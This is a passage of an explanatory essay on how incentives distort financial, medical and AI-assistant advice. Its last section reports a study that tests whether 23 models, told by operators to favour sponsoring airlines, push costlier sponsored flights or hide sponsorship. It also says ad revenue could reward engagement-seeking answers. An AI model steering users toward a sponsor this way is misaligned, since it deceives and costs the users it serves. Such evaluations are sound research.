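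| Salary | Whatever the employer promotes people for | A competitor's product |
| Performance fee | High returns, and often high risk | Safe investments |

The percentage-of-assets fee creates the least obvious conflict. Suppose a client has a $100,000 mortgage at 5% and $200,000 invested through an adviser who charges 1% of that a year. Her investments return 5% a year on average before his fee and 4% after it. Ignoring tax, paying off the mortgage with half of her investments would save her $5,000 a year in interest and cost her $4,000 a year in returns. She would be $1,000 a year better off, with less risk, and he would lose $1,000 a year in fees.

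In the terms of the earlier model, this fee gives him a 1% outcome share plus a commission on deposits. One extra percentage point of return makes her $2,000 richer but raises his next annual fee by only $20. Persuading her to move another $50,000 into the account raises that fee by $500.

Hourly and flat fees give an adviser no reason to prefer one product to another, but they take a larger share of small accounts. Five hours at $300 an hour cost 15% of a $10,000 account and 0.15% of a $1 million one. A salary can also remove the incentive to favor particular products, unless the bank paying it sets sales targets, which work much like commissions.

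A performance fee is the closest to the theory's outcome share, provided the adviser also shares the losses. US law generally lets advisers charge performance fees only to wealthy clients. If a mutual fund's manager charges a performance fee, it must fall with poor performance just as it rises with good performance.

### What mystery shoppers heard

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors to ask advisers about their retirement savings. Some actors held funds that had recently done well and wanted to buy more of the same, which benefits advisers because it leads to more trading. Others held either their employer's stock or a sensible mix of low-fee index funds, and advisers stood to earn more if these clients sold.

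The actors made more than 250 visits to advisers around Boston, according to Schoar (2015). Advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of sessions and pushed actively managed funds, which charge more, in half of them. They pushed active funds even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. On average they failed to correct clients' mistakes, and they tended to reinforce those that made expensive products easier to sell. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

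The advisers' pay could explain this pattern, but so could a sincere belief in active management. A study in India separates the two explanations better. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent mystery shoppers to life insurance agents. The agents overwhelmingly recommended strictly dominated products, meaning that another available choice would have left the customer better off whatever happened. Whole-life insurance, for example, combines cover with a savings plan. A customer could instead buy a cheaper term policy, which provides only the cover, bank the difference and end up with more money. But agents earn a percentage of the premium, and whole-life premiums are much higher.

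The agents also tended to agree with a customer who believed that a product was right for her, even when she was wrong. During the study, a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one type of product. In the 2013 version of the paper, Anagol and colleagues report that agents then recommended other products, which also paid high commissions but didn't require disclosure. Agents who sincerely thought the first product was best would have had little reason to stop recommending it.

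Cafemutual's *Competition, commission disclosure improve quality of advice* (2013), a trade-press report on the study, adds that only 9% of agents gave suitable advice and that agents gave better advice under competition. The second finding is more hopeful than the theory about rival advisers who all earn the same commission.

### Telling the client about the conflict

If clients knew how their advisers were paid, they could discount their advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well people do this.

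In one experiment, participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for more accurate guesses. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggested value from an adviser who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The experimenters told some of the participants whose advisers benefited from high guesses how those advisers were paid.

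Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about their pay, and about $24 if the guesser did. Average guesses in the three conditions were about $14, $17 and $18. Guessers who knew about the conflict took about $6 off the suggestion, compared with about $3 for those who did not, but the suggestions they received were about $4 higher. The informed guessers earned less than the uninformed ones, and their advisers earned more.

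In later experiments, the same three researchers found that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once their clients had been warned. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that disclosure can also put pressure on clients, because turning down the advice then looks like an accusation. The pressure eased when clients could decide in private.

Other laboratory experiments have not always found that disclosure does harm. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters titled their 2013 paper *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In 2014, Sah and Loewenstein found a benefit when advisers could choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the client's interest. Many advisers who would have to disclose the conflict turned the incentive down and gave better advice as a result. Disclosure may therefore do more good by changing which pay advisers accept than by helping clients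 discount their advice.

That benefit depends on advisers having a choice, and many take whatever pay their firm offers. Germany required financial advisers to start each session by explaining in detail how they were paid. Schoar says the rule had no noticeable effect, because an adviser can easily give a client so much information that she never works out the fees.

### A legal duty to the client

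Another approach keeps the pay the same but makes bad advice legally risky. An adviser with a *fiduciary duty* must act in the client's interest, and a client can sue an adviser who does not. In the Boston study, advisers with this duty gave better and less biased advice than registered brokers. But the advisers with the duty had chosen that line of work and their clients paid them differently, so the comparison cannot show how much the duty contributed.

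Egan, Ge and Tang (2020), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied what happened to variable annuity sales when US regulators threatened to impose a fiduciary duty on brokers. A variable annuity is an insurance contract that invests a saver's money in funds and can later pay her an income. Egan, Ge and Tang estimate that sales of these annuities were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

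In April 2015, the US Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary standard for brokers who advise on retirement accounts. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, variable annuity sales fell by 19% over the next year, from $32 billion to $26 billion a quarter, and sales of high-expense ones fell by 52%. The rule had not yet taken effect when sales fell. Insurers also began to offer more low-expense annuities relative to high-expense ones. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018.

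A before-and-after comparison could reflect other changes in the market, but a general loss of interest in annuities would not explain why sales of the expensive ones fell so much further. Egan and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that investors were better off overall, under assumptions they call conservative.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) make a better comparison in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, because courts in some US states have imposed the duty on brokers and courts in others have not. Using records of individual sales of deferred annuities, they find that the duty raises clients' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point. For someone who invests $100,000 for twenty years, a return of 5.25% a year instead of 5% adds about $13,000. The duty also reduces the entry of affected firms by 16%.

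The improvement in returns could have been misleading, because fewer firms entered the market. A duty that only added paperwork would drive out firms without giving the rest any reason to advise better, whereas one that made bad advice more expensive, through lawsuits for example, would give them a reason. Bhattacharya and colleagues use a model to separate the two effects and find evidence of both. In their simulations, making the duty stricter keeps improving the quality of advice and never starts to do harm.

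Schoar supports the duty but would judge an adviser only on whether his advice was sound when he gave it, because sound advice can lose money when markets fall. This standard doesn't punish him for bad luck, as paying him a share of the outcome would. But it requires a court to establish what he knew, just as a developer must establish what an assistant knew before penalizing it for withholding information.

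Brokers who advise on US retirement savings still have no general duty of this kind under federal pension law. The US Department of Labor (2026) removed its latest attempt to impose one, a 2024 rule, on March 18, 2026, after two federal courts in Texas struck it down. The department restored a five-part test from 1975 and has no current plans for a new rule. It argues that the 2024 rule wrongly covered salespeople who had no relationship of trust with the customer, and that securities and state regulators already supervise these salespeople. Registered Funds Regulatory Update's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026) still gave the same account in July.

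Under the restored five-part test, an adviser is a fiduciary only if he gives advice on a regular basis, among other conditions. This matters most when someone changes jobs or retires and moves her savings out of a workplace plan, which may be the largest financial decision she ever makes. Groom's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026) explains that the Labor Department had tried to count a recommendation to move the savings as the start of a regular relationship. Courts found that this reading did not fit the test. A broker who earns a commission on a single transfer can therefore owe the client no fiduciary duty.

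### Banning commissions

Some countries have banned commissions. Since the end of 2012, advisers in the United Kingdom may not take commission from the providers of the retail investments they recommend, and must agree a charge with the client instead. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the regulator found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions. Products became cheaper, although some clients paid more for advice.

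The number of UK advisers fell by roughly a quarter in the year before the ban, and several large banks stopped advising ordinary savers. The same reform raised the qualifications advisers needed, so the ban was not the only cause. Later surveys by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, found that the share of adults who had paid for or received regulated advice in the past year rose from about 6% in 2017 to about 9% in 2024.

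Schoar had worried in 2015 that the ban would favour firms that sell their own funds over independent advisers, or lead to other kinds of side payment. A firm that earns a management fee on its own fund has a reason to prefer that fund even without a commission.

The Netherlands banned commissions on mortgages, life insurance and other complex products in 2013, and on investment services a year later. A Dutch government evaluation in 2018 was broadly favourable and found advisers less focused on selling products. Australia's ban on most investment commissions became compulsory in 2013, and payments under older contracts ended in 2021. Life insurance was exempt, though the government later capped its commissions. Australia had about 28,000 advisers at the end of 2018 and fewer than 16,000 five years later. But in that period advisers also faced new exams, banks withdrew from advice, and a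 public inquiry examined misconduct, so nobody can say how many advisers left because of the ban.

The European Union has so far not adopted a ban. The Commission proposed one, but negotiators for the Parliament and the member states left it out of the deal they reached in December 2025. On November 12, 2026, the Parliament unexpectedly rejected that deal by 300 votes to 286, according to a report by the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. The member states still have to vote, and the two sides could negotiate changes.

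Mulder (2026) writes in *EU Friday* that the rejected directive would have required fund managers to prove that they offer value for money, and blames lobbying by the asset management industry for the rejection. The directive would also have made people who promote investments on social media disclose their deals with the companies behind them, according to *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement by Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal group.

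Most of the votes against came from the left. The German Social Democrat René Repasi objected to the missing ban and to the extra detail about costs, which he thought would overwhelm consumers. The German experience partly supports his second point. The conservative Markus Ferber objected to new layers of regulation. On the same day, the Parliament approved simpler information sheets for financial products, with a short "Product at a glance" section. The sheets make a product easier to understand but do not change the adviser's pay.

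### Whether bad advice is better than none

A ban or a strict duty can leave some people without an adviser, so its value depends on how they would invest without one. Chalmers and Reuter (2020) studied this in the retirement plan of Oregon's public universities in *Is conflicted investment advice better than no advice?* At first, employees could choose a provider whose brokers advised them in person. The plan later removed the brokers and added *target date funds*, which hold a mix of shares and bonds and shift towards bonds as the saver's retirement approaches.

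New employees could no longer choose a broker, so Chalmers and Reuter used earlier employees' choices to predict which of them would have wanted one. When the plan had brokers but no target date funds, brokers helped the employees who wanted one take on market risk, which savers generally need for their money to grow. But brokers also recommended options that paid them higher commissions, and an earlier version of the paper found that clients put more money into funds with higher broker fees. After the brokers were gone, new employees who were predicted to want one mostly chose target date funds.

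In that earlier version, savers of this type without access to brokers had portfolios that compared favourably with those of similar savers who had access. The conflicted advice therefore helped savers when the alternative was choosing alone from a long menu, but helped much less once the menu included a simple fund that provided most of what a broker did. The study covers one plan for university employees, who are better educated than most savers.

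Reuter argues in a review of the market for advice that households that know little about finance are the most likely to benefit from advice, possibly even from conflicted advice. They are also the least likely to notice misconduct, and perhaps the least likely to see why advice is worth paying for. If a commission ban replaces a hidden cost with a visible fee, these households may be the first to stop seeking advice.

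Chang and Szydlowski reach a stronger conclusion in *The Market for Conflicted Advice*, which models advisers competing for customers who differ in how much they know. In the model, banning conflicted fees gives customers better information but leaves them no better off, while educating the least informed customers benefits everyone. The result depends on advisers competing, and the Boston and Indian studies suggest that many customers cannot tell good advice from bad well enough to make advisers compete on quality.

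### Advisers who follow their own advice

All these remedies assume that advisers know how to give better advice than they do. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested this assumption in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* by looking at how Canadian advisers invested their own money. A 2017 version of the paper covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large firms between 1999 and 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*

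The advisers mostly invested their own money the way they told their clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive active funds and diversified too little. After fees, their risk-adjusted returns were about -3% a year, much like their clients'. Before fees, they did slightly worse than their clients, at -0.68% a year against 0.14%, according to CXO Advisory's summary.

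The advisers kept holding bad portfolios after they left the industry and no longer had clients, which suggests they weren't doing it only to make their sales pitch more convincing. Linnainmaa and colleagues also found that differences in advisers' beliefs explain much of the variation in the quality and cost of their advice.

Giving advisers a larger share of the outcome would not have helped these clients, because the advisers already bore the whole outcome of their own investments and still chose badly. Full disclosure would only have passed on their mistaken beliefs. Pay may still matter earlier, since a firm that earns more from expensive funds has a reason to hire advisers who like those funds and to train others to like them. The Canadian finding also does not hold everywhere, since the Indian agents, who changed products when a commission became public, seem to have acted knowingly.

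Years of poor returns did not change the advisers' minds, but it can take many years to distinguish poor investments from bad luck. If a portfolio lags its benchmark by an average of 3 percentage points a year, and the gap typically varies by 6 points from year to year, an investor needs about 16 years of results before the average gap is twice its standard error. But the fees, which made up most of the shortfall, were in the funds' documents from the start.

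## How doctors are paid and what patients get

Unlike an investor, who can look up her returns, a patient who recovers after an operation may never find out whether she needed it. She might have recovered just as well with a cheaper treatment. Economists call such services *credence goods*, because the customer has to take the seller's word for what she needs. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, with repairs as a typical example.

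Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, reduce the problem to four cases, in which a customer has a minor or a major problem and gets a minor or a major treatment. The major treatment cures both problems, and the minor treatment cures only the minor one. She is cured in three of the four cases, including the one where she gets a major treatment for a minor problem, so she can't tell from her recovery whether she was overtreated. Ratings given after the outcome worked well for shoppers who could check a product's features, but they would not reveal overtreatment either.

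### Equal margins

Suppose a cure is worth $150 to a patient. The minor treatment costs the doctor $20 and the major one $60, and one patient in four has the major problem. The patient can check which treatment she got, but not whether it was the right one. If the doctor charges $50 for the minor treatment and $90 for the major one, he earns $30 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong treatment. She pays $60 on average, which leaves her $90 better off.

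If he charges $100 for the major treatment, he earns $40 on it and recommends it to everyone. The patient is then only $50 better off. Of the $40 she loses, the doctor gains $10, and the other $30 is spent on treatment that three in four patients did not need. If the minor treatment were more profitable, he would recommend it to everyone, and a quarter of his patients would stay ill.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that doctors who set their own prices would choose the same margin on every treatment if patients can work out from the prices what each doctor will recommend. The doctor who charges $50 and $100 could switch to $89 and $129. He would earn $69 on every patient instead of $40, and his patients would still be $1 better off on average because he would stop giving unnecessary treatment.

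The proof assumes that patients are alike, that they stay with the doctor who diagnosed them, and that they know what each treatment costs the doctor. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call the last assumption very strong. In much of medicine, governments or insurers set the fees, and insured patients have little reason to compare them, so unequal margins can last for decades.

Equal margins remove the doctor's motive to mislead, because he earns the same whatever the patient chooses. This scheme doesn't require anyone to measure her health. But since he has no share in the outcome, he has no positive reason to be right. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent doctor gives the correct treatment, and note that a slight dislike of mistreating patients would have the same effect. They leave out the effort of diagnosis, and equal margins pay the doctor nothing for an extra hour spent finding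 the right treatment.

### Four ways to pay a doctor

The usual forms of pay rarely produce equal margins. The table keeps the treatment costs of $20 and $60.

| Form of pay | Doctor earns on the minor treatment | Doctor earns on the major treatment | Most profitable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for service, at cost plus half | $10 | $30 | Major treatment for everyone |
| Fixed sum of $50 per patient | $30 | -$10 | Minor treatment for everyone |
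| Salary, with the employer paying the costs | $0 | $0 | Either |
| Pay for results, $70 per cure | $50 if it cures her, -$20 if not | $10 | The right treatment |

Paying for results is the only scheme that gives the doctor a reason to choose correctly, but it also makes him prefer not to see patients with major problems. He earns $10 on a patient with a major problem and $50 on one with a minor problem.

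*How payment systems affect physicians' provision behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011) compared the first two forms of pay in a laboratory experiment. Medical students acted as doctors and chose how many services to give patients in different states of health. According to NCPA's *How Much do Financial Incentives Matter to Physicians?*, the students kept what they earned, and the researchers turned the patients' benefits into donations to a charity that treats real patients.

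The students gave too many services under fee for service and too few under the fixed sum. The benefit to patients also considerably influenced their choices. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues found that patients who needed a lot of care did better under fee for service, and patients who needed little did better under the fixed sum. A health system that pays every doctor the same way is therefore likely to serve one of these groups badly.

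Practising doctors respond to fees too. In 1997 Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, merged its 210 payment areas into 89, which raised fees in some places and lowered them in others. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, estimate that a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3% more care. The number of elective procedures, such as cataract surgery, changed strongly with fees, while the number of dialysis and cancer procedures hardly changed. This is the pattern to expect from doctors who care about both income and patients, because a fee influences their choice most when the options are about equally good for the patient.

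Among patients with heart disease, the extra care had no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The study also can't show whether doctors misled anyone, because the higher fees might have paid for appointments that patients already wanted.

### Doctors who earn nothing from the prescription

Two experiments in China tested the doctors' motives more directly. At the time, Chinese hospitals sold most of the drugs their doctors prescribed, at a 15% markup, and doctors' bonuses often depended on hospital revenue. A patient could remove the doctor's profit by saying she would buy the drugs elsewhere.

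Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, analysed 196 visits to leading Beijing hospitals in 2010. Two testers, one of them Lu, posed as relatives of an elderly man living in another region and presented his test results. They varied whether he had government insurance and whether they would buy the drugs at the hospital. In about half the visits, his results included a raised level of triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The level looked abnormal, but medical guidelines did not recommend drugs for it.

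| | Doctor profits from the drugs | Doctor does not profit |
|---|---|---|
| Insured: monthly cost of diabetes and blood pressure drugs | 425 yuan | 325 yuan |
| Uninsured: monthly cost of the same drugs | 299 yuan | 307 yuan |
| Insured: given an unneeded triglyceride drug | 64% | 28% |
| Uninsured: given an unneeded triglyceride drug | 40% | 40% |

When doctors earned nothing from a prescription, the difference in price between insured and uninsured patients' drugs was small and not statistically significant. This counts against the explanation that insured patients got more expensive drugs because doctors chose better drugs for patients who could afford them. For uninsured patients, the doctor's profit made almost no difference to the price of the drugs prescribed. Lu suggests that a doctor who wants the sale has to keep the bill low enough for these patients to pay.

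The right-hand column also shows that changing how doctors are paid can't prevent every unneeded prescription. More than a quarter of doctors prescribed the unneeded drug when they had nothing to gain from it, either out of habit or because they held mistaken beliefs like those of the Canadian financial advisers.

*Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand* (Currie, Lin and Meng, 2012) criticized an earlier version of Lu's study. In some cases both testers had seen the same doctor within a week, and Lu's results were no longer statistically significant when those visits were excluded. Currie and colleagues trained a larger group of students to describe identical mild flu symptoms, for which antibiotics were inappropriate, and changed one part of the script at a time.

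| What the student added to the script | Share prescribed antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.3% |
| Gave the doctor a small gift | 50.0% |
| Showed knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate | 43.3% |
| Said they would buy any drugs elsewhere | 11.7% |
| Showed knowledge and would buy elsewhere | 8.3% |

If doctors had prescribed antibiotics because they believed the drugs would help, or that patients wanted them, it should have mattered little where patients bought them. Currie and colleagues conclude that most of the overprescribing came from the profit. The patient's knowledge reduced overprescribing much less than removing the profit did, perhaps because a patient who can make one remark about antibiotics may still know little about medicine.

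However, doctors gave significantly worse service to students who planned to buy elsewhere and so offered them no profit. They may have been annoyed at losing the sale, but the equal-margins model would also predict this once effort matters, because a doctor with nothing to gain from either answer has little reason to spend time on the question.

China has since ended the markup in public hospitals. According to *The VIP Effect in Medicine*, this shifted doctors' incentives from drugs to other medical services. Removing the margin on drugs does not make the margins equal if other services still have one. *Physician Agency in China* (2019) found a similar side effect from another rule, which required doctors to reduce drugs as a share of total medical spending. Doctors prescribed fewer drugs but, for insured patients only, increased other spending enough to keep the total the same.

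### Why insurance makes patients easier to persuade

In Lu's study, insured patients got worse advice than uninsured ones, and the persuasion model from the first section gives a reason. Suppose an operation costs a patient 1 and is worth 2 to her if she needs it and nothing if she doesn't. She will agree to it only if she thinks there is at least a 0.5 chance that she needs it. If the chance is 0.3 before she sees the doctor, she faces the same gamble as the shopper in that section, and a doctor on pure commission can operate on at most 60% of such patients. If insurance pays a fifth of the price, she will agree at a chance of 0.4, so he can operate on up to 75%, including more patients who don't need it.

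*Physicians as Persuaders* (Xiang, 2019) fits a model of this kind to insurance claims for neck arthritis from a Chinese city. The doctor in the model values the patient's utility and his own pay, much like an assistant with an outcome share plus a commission. Surgery for neck arthritis is usually optional. After a policy change raised the charge for surgery relative to other treatment, surgery became nearly three times as common, with no clear effect on how many patients returned to hospital within 30 days. The increase was 1.5 times as large among better-insured patients.

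Xiang estimates that the average doctor gives a dollar of his own pay the same weight as eight dollars of the patient's costs. About 8% of patients had surgery, and nearly half of them would have refused it if they had known what the doctor knew. In the model, removing the doctor's financial incentive leads to the same decisions as fully informing the patient. Halving the patients' share of the cost would raise their welfare by about 8% through lower bills, but doctors would also misdirect patients more, which would cancel nearly all of that gain.

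These figures depend heavily on the model, since the claims do not record what doctors told patients. Xiang assumes that patients know how their doctor is paid and discount the doctor's advice correctly. Patients who discount it too little would be easier to mislead.

### When the patient is a doctor

Studying doctors as patients tests the value of full information more directly. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) compared 3,286 Californian doctors having their first child with other first-time mothers from well-educated families. Under fee for service, obstetricians typically earn a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery, although the operation takes less time on average.

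In hospitals not owned by health insurers, 29% of mothers who weren't doctors had caesareans. The rate among mothers who were doctors was about 2 percentage points lower after adjusting for medical risks. The choice of hospital explained only about a fifth of this gap. The whole gap came from caesareans decided on during labour, when guidelines are often ambiguous and a patient has no time to get a second opinion. Among the doctors, those in specialties with more relevant knowledge had fewer caesareans.

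Hospitals owned by insurers reverse the incentive. They bear the cost of caesareans themselves and pay nearly all their doctors a salary, and medical groups that stay under budget can earn extra. In these hospitals, only 26% of mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean. Mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital once Johnson and Rehavi adjusted for risk. How obstetricians were paid therefore seems to have affected only the patients who could not judge the advice themselves.

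Mothers who were doctors and their babies also had fewer health problems after the birth, so these mothers do not seem to have gone without operations they needed. Doctors differ from other patients in many ways, including how likely their colleagues think they are to sue. Johnson and Rehavi argue that such differences could explain one of these findings but not the whole pattern.

### Payments from drug companies

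A patient may guess that a surgeon earns more from surgery. She is much less likely to know that a drug company has paid her doctor, so she cannot discount his advice as the equal-margins result requires. Some of these payments are meals, trips or speaking fees with no explicit conditions. Others are outright commissions, and Currie and colleagues cite kickbacks in China of up to 20% of a prescription's value.

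Companies prefer to pay doctors who already like their drugs, so simply comparing paid and unpaid doctors would exaggerate the effect of payment on prescribing. Chatterji, in *Physician Industry Interactions Persuasion and Welfare*, instead uses differences in payment that result from hospitals' conflict-of-interest policies, which also affect payments to other doctors in the region. These differences have less to do with a doctor's own opinion of the drug. The average payment raised prescribing of the company's drug by 73%.

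Some of those extra prescriptions may be good ones, if a doctor learns about a better drug from a sales visit. Chatterji estimates that payments reduce the total benefit to everyone involved unless they are closely enough associated with useful information, or with clinical gains that the demand estimates don't capture.

Doctors may not notice the influence. In a 2001 study that Currie and colleagues describe, use of a drug tripled after its maker sponsored a teaching session at a hospital, although the doctors could not remember who the sponsor was. Disclosure had mixed results with financial advisers, and it can hardly help doctors correct for an influence they are unaware of.

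### Pay for results

Pay for results is the closest medicine comes to rewarding an adviser by the patient's realized utility, but in practice it mostly rewards what is easier to measure. In 2004 the United Kingdom began paying family doctors for meeting 146 quality targets, worth up to about a quarter of their income. Many targets were for recording a patient's blood pressure or bringing it below a set level, and few came close to measuring how she felt or how long she lived.

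In 2009, Stephen Campbell and colleagues reported on the first years of the scheme. Care for asthma and diabetes improved faster at first, while care for heart disease was already improving and did not speed up. By 2007, improvement had slowed for all three conditions, and the parts of asthma and heart disease care that earned no extra pay had got worse. The extra pay seems to have led to some real improvement in the care it rewarded, partly at the expense of the rest. A forecasting score that leaves out side effects works the same way.

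The doctors could also exclude patients from a target, for instance if a treatment was unsuitable for them. This protects patients from doctors who would treat them just to meet the target, but it also lets a practice exclude its most difficult cases. Tim Doran and colleagues found in 2006 that practices typically excluded about 6% of patients, and that a few excluded far more.

Surgeons can decline difficult cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. These report cards put surgeons' reputations at stake rather than their fees, but the incentive is similar. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for surgery.

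Dranove and colleagues compared older heart patients in these two states with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards appeared, surgeons did more bypass operations but shifted them from sicker patients to healthier ones. Patients were better matched to hospitals, as intended, but costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The study covers only the first few years, before low-quality hospitals had much time to improve or close.

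Several studies of New York had concluded the opposite, that the report cards greatly improved care. Those studies counted only patients who had the operation, which can be very misleading. Suppose surgeons can operate on 50 of 100 patients. Half the patients are sick, and surgery cuts their risk of dying from 20% to 10%. The other half have a 2% risk with or without surgery. If surgeons operate on the sick patients, 10% of those operated on die, and about 6 of the 100 patients die in total. If they operate on the healthy patients instead, the death rate after surgery falls to 2%, but about 11 of the 100 die.

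Supporters of report cards reply that the published figures can be adjusted for how ill each patient was, as New York's were. This is called *risk adjustment*. In the earlier payment example, the doctor would be paid $110 instead of $70 for curing a major problem, so he would earn $50 on either kind of patient and have no reason to turn away those with major problems. This works only if someone else reports how serious the problem was, because the doctor could otherwise call a minor problem major and collect $110 for a treatment that cost him $20.

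Risk adjustment can limit selection in this way, but Dranove and colleagues give reasons to think it will be incomplete. Surgeons know things about their patients that the database doesn't record. Suppose the formula predicts a 4% death rate for patients with diabetes, when the true rate is 2% for mild cases and 6% for severe ones. A surgeon who takes only the mild cases will then have half the predicted death rate without being any better. Weaker surgeons also have an added reason to prefer healthy patients, because their results with those patients are almost as good as anyone's.

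Even when a formula is right on average, a surgeon's results depend partly on luck. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year, each with a 2% risk of death, will have five or more deaths in about one year in twenty. If a bad ranking would hurt him more than a good one would help, he may avoid the sickest patients because their results are the least predictable. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reviews this work and a later study, and concludes that report cards both improve quality and affect which patients surgeons choose, but only when the report cards are public.

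A better remedy may be to count everyone who might have had the operation, including patients the surgeon turned away. Dranove and colleagues did this by following all older patients admitted with a heart attack, an emergency that gives hospitals little chance to choose whom they admit. Pennsylvania later published outcomes for heart attack patients as well, so a patient's death counts in a hospital's figures even if the hospital refused to operate on her.

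## AI assistants that earn money from advertisers

Most people who use AI assistants pay nothing for them, and advertisers increasingly cover the cost. The money goes to the developer or to a company that builds on the model, so the model has no income to protect. An advertiser's interest can still affect the model's advice through its training, its instructions or the material it reads.

### How the money comes in

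OpenAI began showing ads on February 9, 2026, to US adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar per weekly user. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

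Advertisers pay for each view or click. Developers can also earn commissions on sales. For example, in 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and said that merchants would pay a small fee on each purchase.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collected the companies' official positions as of May 2026.

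| Assistant | Commercial feature | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers | Labelled, separate, no influence on answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, matched to the whole conversation | Separate from the answer, with an explanation of the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Existing ad auctions choose the ads |
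| Meta AI | Shopping mode; chats may personalize ads on Meta's other services | Does not disclose whether advertisers can pay for a place in answers |
| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads, no advertiser influence, no unsolicited product placements |

Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly describes an auction for inserting sponsored content into the text of an answer, although researchers have designed such auctions in academic papers. Anthropic's policy for Claude resembles a ban on commissions for human advisers. OpenAI defends ads by saying that they pay for free access, which is similar to the usual objection to commission bans.

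### What OpenAI promises and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that OpenAI optimizes answers for what is most helpful. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. During the test, OpenAI kept ads out of conversations about health and politics and did not show them to users it believed to be under 18. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

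According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI separates ChatGPT's ads from its answers partly by using one system to write the answer and another to read the conversation and look for suitable ads.

This arrangement can stop an advertiser from buying a sentence in an answer, but the developer still earns more from some answers than others. Suppose someone asks whether to replace a five-year-old laptop. "Keep it" may end the conversation, while a guide to new laptops may lead to more questions and a click on an ad. If the developer trained the model to increase anything that rises with ad revenue, such as conversation length, the training would reward the second answer even though it contained no ad. OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for this, but users cannot see what it rewards in training.

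Outside audits have started by examining the ads. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa set up 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, mostly for consumer goods, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) presented the analysis for the Brookings Institution in October. Wired asked ChatGPT 500 questions and saw ads after about 20% of those that opened a new conversation, most often about travel, according to LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026).

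Knowing who sees ads is not enough to tell whether ads change the answers, so an auditor could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the recommendations. But this comparison would not detect a bias that training had put into everyone's answers.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

Many companies build assistants on someone else's model and write its instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models behave when those instructions favour a sponsor. They sort these conflicts of interest into seven kinds, drawing on linguistics and advertising law. Their experiments check whether a model recommends a more expensive sponsored product, mentions it without being asked, praises it unfairly, hides its price or the sponsorship, or promotes unnecessary or harmful services.

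In the main experiment, the model is the assistant on a flight-booking website and has instructions to favour three sponsoring airlines. A customer needs to fly to Mumbai that day. The model has to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500 and another costing $500 to $699. It is also given a detail about the customer, such as that she is a neurosurgeon or works in fast food. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type, and reasoning or no reasoning.

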